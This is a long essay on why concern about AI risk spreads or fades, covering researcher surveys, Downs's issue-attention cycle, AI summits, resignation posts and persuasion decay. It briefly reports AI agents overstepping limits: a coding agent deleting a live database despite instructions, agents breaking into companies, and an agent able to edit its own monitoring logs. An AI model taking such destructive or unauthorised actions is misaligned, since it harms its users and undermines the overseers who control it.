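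The technique of training with human feedback spread, but an engineer can use it to make a chatbot polite without knowing that its inventors were worried about misaligned goals. She may also not know its main weakness, which is that people can only reward answers they can judge. This is the problem of scalable oversight, a term that 58% of Field's respondents had never heard of or had only heard of.

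Field's survey measured familiarity with arguments, but the claim is about techniques, so the survey doesn't refute it. It does show that an argument can circulate for well over a decade without becoming common knowledge in the field it concerns. Knowing about instrumental convergence doesn't improve a benchmark score or help a product launch, so engineers have little reason to learn about it. A technique that makes systems safer but slower or more expensive may spread no better, since a company that adopts it is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

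When ideas do spread among researchers, the messenger seems to matter, as it did when doctors took up a new antibiotic. The researcher Vael Gates, whose interviews with about 100 AI experts Field used to write his questions, found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to anything more philosophical.

### Knowing, accepting and changing how one works

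Gates's interviews were long enough to go through the argument and answer objections. In a follow-up survey some months later, about half of respondents said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about a quarter said it had led them to do something new at work. The survey had no comparison group, and some respondents may have answered to please the interviewer. Still, the gap between the two shares suggests that people can accept an argument without acting on it.

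Some researchers know the argument well and reject it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has debated the subject for years and puts the risk below 1%, so more explanation is unlikely to change his mind.

Others accept that the danger is serious but draw opposite conclusions about what to do. In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes some of the interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and stays because he believes his work directly reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through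 its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so the interviews can't show which response is more common.

The larger surveys suggest that many researchers who see a serious risk don't want to slow down. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In the same survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment at 10% or more. If similar people answered both questions, at least 17% of researchers put the risk that high but didn't choose a slower pace. In the UCL survey, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

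The theory that researchers would worry more if they knew more applies the deficit model to engineers, treating them as the uninformed public. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the UCL survey, found that AI researchers themselves tend to apply this model to everyone else.

### Engineers who deploy systems they did not build

Most engineers who work with AI connect someone else's model to a hospital's records, a bank's payments or a company's code, and will never train a large model themselves. They decide which files the model can open, which actions need a person's approval, what the logs record and how to switch it off, but they can't change its goals.

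Ideas about control often reach engineers as security advice. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, includes "excessive agency" in its top ten for applications built on language models. It advises giving a system no more functions, permissions or independence than the task requires. An engineer can follow this advice without having a view on superintelligence, and it would limit what a misaligned system could do, at least until the system was capable enough to get around the limits.

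Accidents also show why telling an agent not to do something is a weaker safeguard than withholding the access it would need. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a businessman's live database after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating the databases that customers use for development from the live ones. The incident isn't evidence of instrumental convergence, since there is no sign that the agent was protecting itself.

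Expert surveys mostly miss these engineers because they find participants through published papers. Field's survey had about 14 respondents from industry, and 77% of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underrepresents even the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Nobody seems to have surveyed ordinary software engineers on whether they understand how a system could escape control. A practical test might work better than a list of terms. Researchers could ask engineers to review the design of an AI agent that can edit its own monitoring logs, and count how many object.

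## Why the ideas last or fade

Public interest in a danger can collapse while the danger stays the same. The economist Anthony Downs wrote *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) when pollution had suddenly become one of Americans' main concerns. He argued that the way people see most domestic crises depends less on real conditions than on a cycle of "heightening public interest and then increasing boredom". If AI risk follows that cycle, the alarm of 2026 will pass, and campaigners have limited time to turn it into laws and institutions.

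### The issue-attention cycle

Downs's issue-attention cycle has five stages, which vary in length from one issue to another.

1. The problem exists, and may already be severe, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can solve the problem soon.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that some of the cost would fall on those who benefit from the problem.
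4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up earlier keep working.

Downs expected this path for problems that most people don't suffer from, that come from arrangements many people benefit from, and that are too dull to hold an audience. Few people have suffered from a loss of control over AI and hundreds of millions find AI useful, so his theory predicts that the public will lose interest. But film studios have made money from the idea for decades, so it may hold an audience better than most problems do.

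Downs based the stages on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea against 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak in these changes. For the environment, 67% of them came between 1970 and mid-1982. The peaks usually came while public concern was highest or just afterwards.

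They also found that government activity in five policy areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The choice of areas weakens this result, however. Their table shows that education, one of the five, peaked in the last period they studied, so there was no later period to compare. They also left out housing, where activity peaked in the 1940s and was about the same per decade afterwards as before.

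Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs never made clear whether governments act before or after people realise the cost of solving a problem. If governments act before, the public may lose interest, but an agency will already exist with staff, a budget and a reason to defend itself.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

From 2023, attention to AI risk seemed to follow Downs's stages closely. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction caused alarm that spring, and by November Britain had held a summit and founded what is now the AI Security Institute. Over the next two years, discussion turned mainly to the drawbacks of acting on the risk. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 after companies argued that it would hold back innovation. The titles of the international summits also changed.

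| Place and date | Official title | What governments emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | A declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment and adoption; the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration |
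| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Economic development and wider access to AI |

At the Paris summit, JD Vance told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. AI safety returned to the agenda in May 2026, three months after the New Delhi summit, when American and Chinese leaders discussed it in Beijing. This was before the summer's break-ins and resignations, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* attributes Washington's new interest in the subject to the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were more capable than earlier models.

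Downs's theory allows for a revival but doesn't predict when one will come or how large it will be. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who wrote a newspaper column, saw media coverage of the environment go through the cycle twice. According to Meadows, reporters discover a danger, exaggerate it, look for doubters once everyone is frightened, and then drop the subject until they find something new. The first wave of environmental coverage lasted almost a decade, so two quieter years for AI could be a pause within one long wave or the gap between two.

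Search data fit the theory less well. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had died by suicide after using a chatbot. This suggests that the alarm of 2023 was mostly among experts, journalists and governments, and that the wider public had little interest that could fade.

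Google Trends, the usual source of data on search interest, shows searches as a share of the busiest point on the chart, so a term can look close to zero because another term is far more popular. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a LessWrong post, describes steady growth in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" in 2025, with a jump on 5 June that ended abruptly on 1 August. One reader suggested a European Commission consultation as the cause, but its dates didn't fit. Public interest rarely stops overnight, so the jump may have come from automated searches or a change in how Google counted.

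Awareness is harder to reconcile with the cycle, because the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction rose in every survey from 2022 to 2026, including the quiet years. Awareness may keep rising even when attention falls, as long as more people learn of the risk each month than forget it. People can also learn of it from a headline without ever searching for it.

### Why one resignation spread

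Warnings with similar content have reached audiences of very different sizes. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three people who resigned from AI companies and posted their reasons on X. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Jacob Coxon's post had more than 100 million within days.

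Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public turned against data centres between Geoffrey Hinton's warning, when he left Google in May 2023, and Coxon's. In three polling series, a roughly even three-way split became majority opposition in February and March 2026. Coxon's warning, unlike Hinton's, therefore reached people who were already angry with the industry.

That is plausible, but three posts are too few to test it, and they differed in other ways. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by 2030. A senior colleague also backed Coxon within a day, and AI agents had broken into companies that summer.

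Luck may also have affected which ideas lasted. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a website where more than 14,000 people could download unknown songs. They divided most of these people into eight separate groups, and people could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Someone who reposts a warning because thousands of others have done so is behaving much like a listener who chose a song because it was already popular.

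Lichtenberg also applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade". People find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views don't make him more likely to be right than Sharma was.

### How fast persuasion wears off

A message can reach millions of people and persuade many of them for only a few days. Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomise when and where its television advertisements ran. According to Washington Monthly (2012), a week of advertising raised Perry's share of the vote by 4.73 percentage points per 1,000 gross rating points, an amount at which the average viewer sees an advertisement about ten times. A week later the effect was −0.17 percentage points, effectively zero.

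J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, calculates that a campaign's heaviest week of advertising cost less than $5 per vote. The week cost about $3 million, and a shift of 5 points among 14 million voters is 700,000 people. A campaign that advertised two weeks before the election would have spent the same money and gained almost no votes.

Researchers often describe this kind of decline with a half-life, the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear:

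effect remaining = effect at first × (½)^(time passed ÷ half-life)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a film raises the share of its audience who call AI a serious danger by 10 percentage points, and the effect halves every two weeks. The effect falls to 5 points after two weeks, 2.5 after four and about 0.6 after eight.

Measured half-lives of persuasive effects differ a great deal. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated a half-life of about four days for advertisements in the 2000 presidential race and only one or two days in the 2006 races for governor and Congress. The effects of conversation seem to last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI system for about nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. If the effect shrank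 by the same proportion each day, its half-life was about three weeks.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a related experiment on giving to charity, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later, whether people had talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser.

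However, some of the effect can last longer than a single half-life implies. If the presidential advertisements had run at a constant rate and their effects had all faded with a four-day half-life, about 70% of the effect on election day would have come from the final week. Hill and colleagues found that only about half did, so part of the effect of earlier advertisements must have faded much more slowly.

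Hill and colleagues attribute the fading effect of advertisements to how people form opinions. Most people answer a question with whatever they remember, so an advertisement affects their answer only while they remember it. Others judge each argument as they hear it and keep that judgment after they forget the argument. In an experiment on urban growth that Hill and colleagues cite, most people's opinions had largely returned to what they were before after 21 days, but the few who most enjoyed thinking hard kept their new ones. A person who works through a book on AI risk may therefore stay persuaded longer than someone who watches a clip. One reason may be that people who read such books are more likely to enjoy thinking hard.

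Repetition can also sustain an effect. In the invented example, suppose people see a new film every two weeks and the effects add up. The shift would eventually vary between 10 points just before each film and 20 just after it. In reality, later films would add less because some viewers would already agree. Even so, a campaign with steady funding could maintain a shift in opinion that a single expensive event could not.

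Nobody appears to have measured how quickly the effect of a message about AI risk fades. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* is a follow-up study in the sense that it tested more news items than an earlier study had. It compared people's concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after they saw an item. Vael Gates's follow-up survey of AI researchers relied on their own accounts of whether their beliefs had changed.

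At the Harvard talk, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, according to Kestin and Soares. If that rise faded as quickly as the effect of the AI conversations in Britain, 4 or 5 of the 12 points would have remained a month later.

### What keeps the subject alive

A real event can hold attention better than an argument because each event gives people something new to remember. The suicide story in August 2025 increased searches for "AI regulation", which two open letters and a summit had not done. Campaigners can't plan such events.

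Institutions can outlast the events that prompt governments to create them. Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit and kept them when official interest moved elsewhere. Peters and Hogwood distinguish between maintaining an organisation, ending it and replacing it with another that has a similar purpose. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to security and crime. Four months later, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments therefore still had staff who could test AI models when politicians became alarmed again in 2026, although an institute can also outlive its original purpose.

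Laws that require regular reports bring AI risk back to public attention on a schedule. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about critical safety incidents. From 2027, the state must publish a summary every year, which will give reporters a reason to write about AI risk even when no one has leaked information or resigned. But if the report is dull and full of minor incidents, readers might conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

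Courses work differently because they get new students every year, so they don't depend on past students staying interested. A lecturer who adds the argument about losing control of AI to a syllabus when people are alarmed will probably keep teaching it after the alarm fades. The students may forget most of it, but some will take jobs in which they need it.

Daily experience can keep AI in people's minds without reminding them of its risks. Google lists coding, writing and maths as the most common American searches for the "best AI" for a task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that optimism about AI products grew unevenly in international surveys from 2022 to 2025. A person who gets help with homework every evening has hundreds of pleasant experiences to set against one frightening article. Someone who loses a job to the same software has a bad experience of it, but neither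 person has learned anything about whether a more capable system could be controlled.

### What wears it down

Predictions with dates attract attention and then expire. Coxon warned that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and "AI 2027" has the year in its title. If nothing dramatic has happened by January 2028, many people will conclude that the warnings were wrong, even though "AI 2027" also treated later dates as likely.

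Vague predictions are safer for the forecaster but almost impossible to check. If Evan Hubinger is right that there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in that time. A decade without extinction would only slightly favour a sceptic who had put the chance at zero, because the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 100% and Hubinger gave it 90%. Most people don't compare probabilities this way, and instead remember that someone predicted the end of the world and it didn't come.

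Evidence from weather forecasting suggests that false alarms can be dangerous. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. Unlike warnings about AI, however, tornado warnings concern the next hour, and people get many of them in a lifetime.

Some people also get tired of bad news in general. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. If fatigue with AI warnings were the main influence, each resignation should have drawn less interest than the one before. Sharma's did, but Coxon's drew far more, so fatigue is not permanent.

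Party loyalty can stop an idea from spreading without making people forget it. In the late 1990s, a little under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans, though people in both parties had heard a great deal about it. AI risk has not yet divided the parties as clearly. After Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. But Democrats campaigned against data centres in the midterms, and Republicans who want to defend the centres may find it convenient to dismiss other complaints about AI too.

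### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many people distrust warnings about AI because some of the best-known ones come from people who sell it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Those who see such a warning as marketing think it promotes the product, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

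Axios replies that influential people have said the same for years. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Musk and Amodei both run AI companies, so their estimates are weak evidence against the charge. Hinton and Coxon are harder to dismiss because Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic.

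Other critics think the warnings are terrible marketing. In a column republished by the website Dossier after the midterms, a writer who describes himself as pro-AI accuses Amodei of making the case against his own industry and asks why executives keep building something they call so dangerous. He cites a Gallup poll in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Executives usually answer that somebody else would build it anyway and take less care. That may be true, but a company that simply wanted to carry on would give the same answer.

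Frightening warnings about AI could impress investors and put off voters at the same time, so both criticisms may be right. Researchers could test the first effect by showing business customers the same product description, with or without a warning from the chief executive, and asking what they would pay.

A different charge is that big companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep smaller rivals out. Vance made it at a Senate hearing in 2024, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system a year earlier. The economic reasoning is sound, because Google could easily afford a $10 million licence that would put a start-up out of business.

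The industry's later behaviour does not fit this charge well. OpenAI opposed California's safety bill in 2024, and its president is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws. SB 53 also protects small companies by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A firm may still support one rule and oppose another, so who would gain has to be judged separately for each proposal.

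The economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested people can support the same rule. His example was laws banning Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists support on principle and bootleggers support because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, with worried researchers as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. He has invested heavily in AI and later helped fund the campaign against state AI laws, so the same question about motives applies to him.

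Private documents make it hard to maintain that the warnings are a hoax, as some opponents claim, because they suggest that people who give the warnings believe them. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that almost certainly nobody could. He had no product to promote, and the email became public only through a lawsuit. Researchers are worried too, with the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey putting the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5%. None of this shows that the warnings are correct, since people can sincerely believe something false.

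Most listeners can't check the technical argument, so judging the speaker is a reasonable substitute, even though a speaker's motives have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. This explains why conservatives in the 2026 dial tests dismissed warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei but took the story of an actual break-in seriously. Companies now face suspicion from both directions. In November 2026, the headlines of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) included an accusation that Anthropic was being reckless as it went public.

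### Nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war has risen and fallen at least twice. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

Trippenbach and colleagues credit the film with changing both opinion and policy. They argue that it succeeded, where warnings of extinction from AI have failed, because people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. However, more than half of Americans alive in 1983 had been born after that war. The effect on opinion is also doubtful, since the political scientist William Adams and colleagues surveyed people just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views. The film did affect Ronald Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".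 Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but he had other reasons to sign, so the diary doesn't prove that the film caused the treaty.

Public fear of nuclear war subsided as the Cold War ended, but the danger had fallen too, so an earlier decline fits Downs's theory better. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans called nuclear war the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The world's stock of warheads was still growing and would roughly double by 1986.

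Boyer partly attributes the fading of public concern about nuclear weapons to the 1963 treaty that moved American, Soviet and British nuclear tests underground. The treaty eased parents' worries about radioactive fallout in their children's milk but left the weapons in place. Laws that protect children from chatbots or lower electricity bills near data centres could have the same effect on AI. People would have less to complain about, and companies could keep building more capable systems with fewer people watching.
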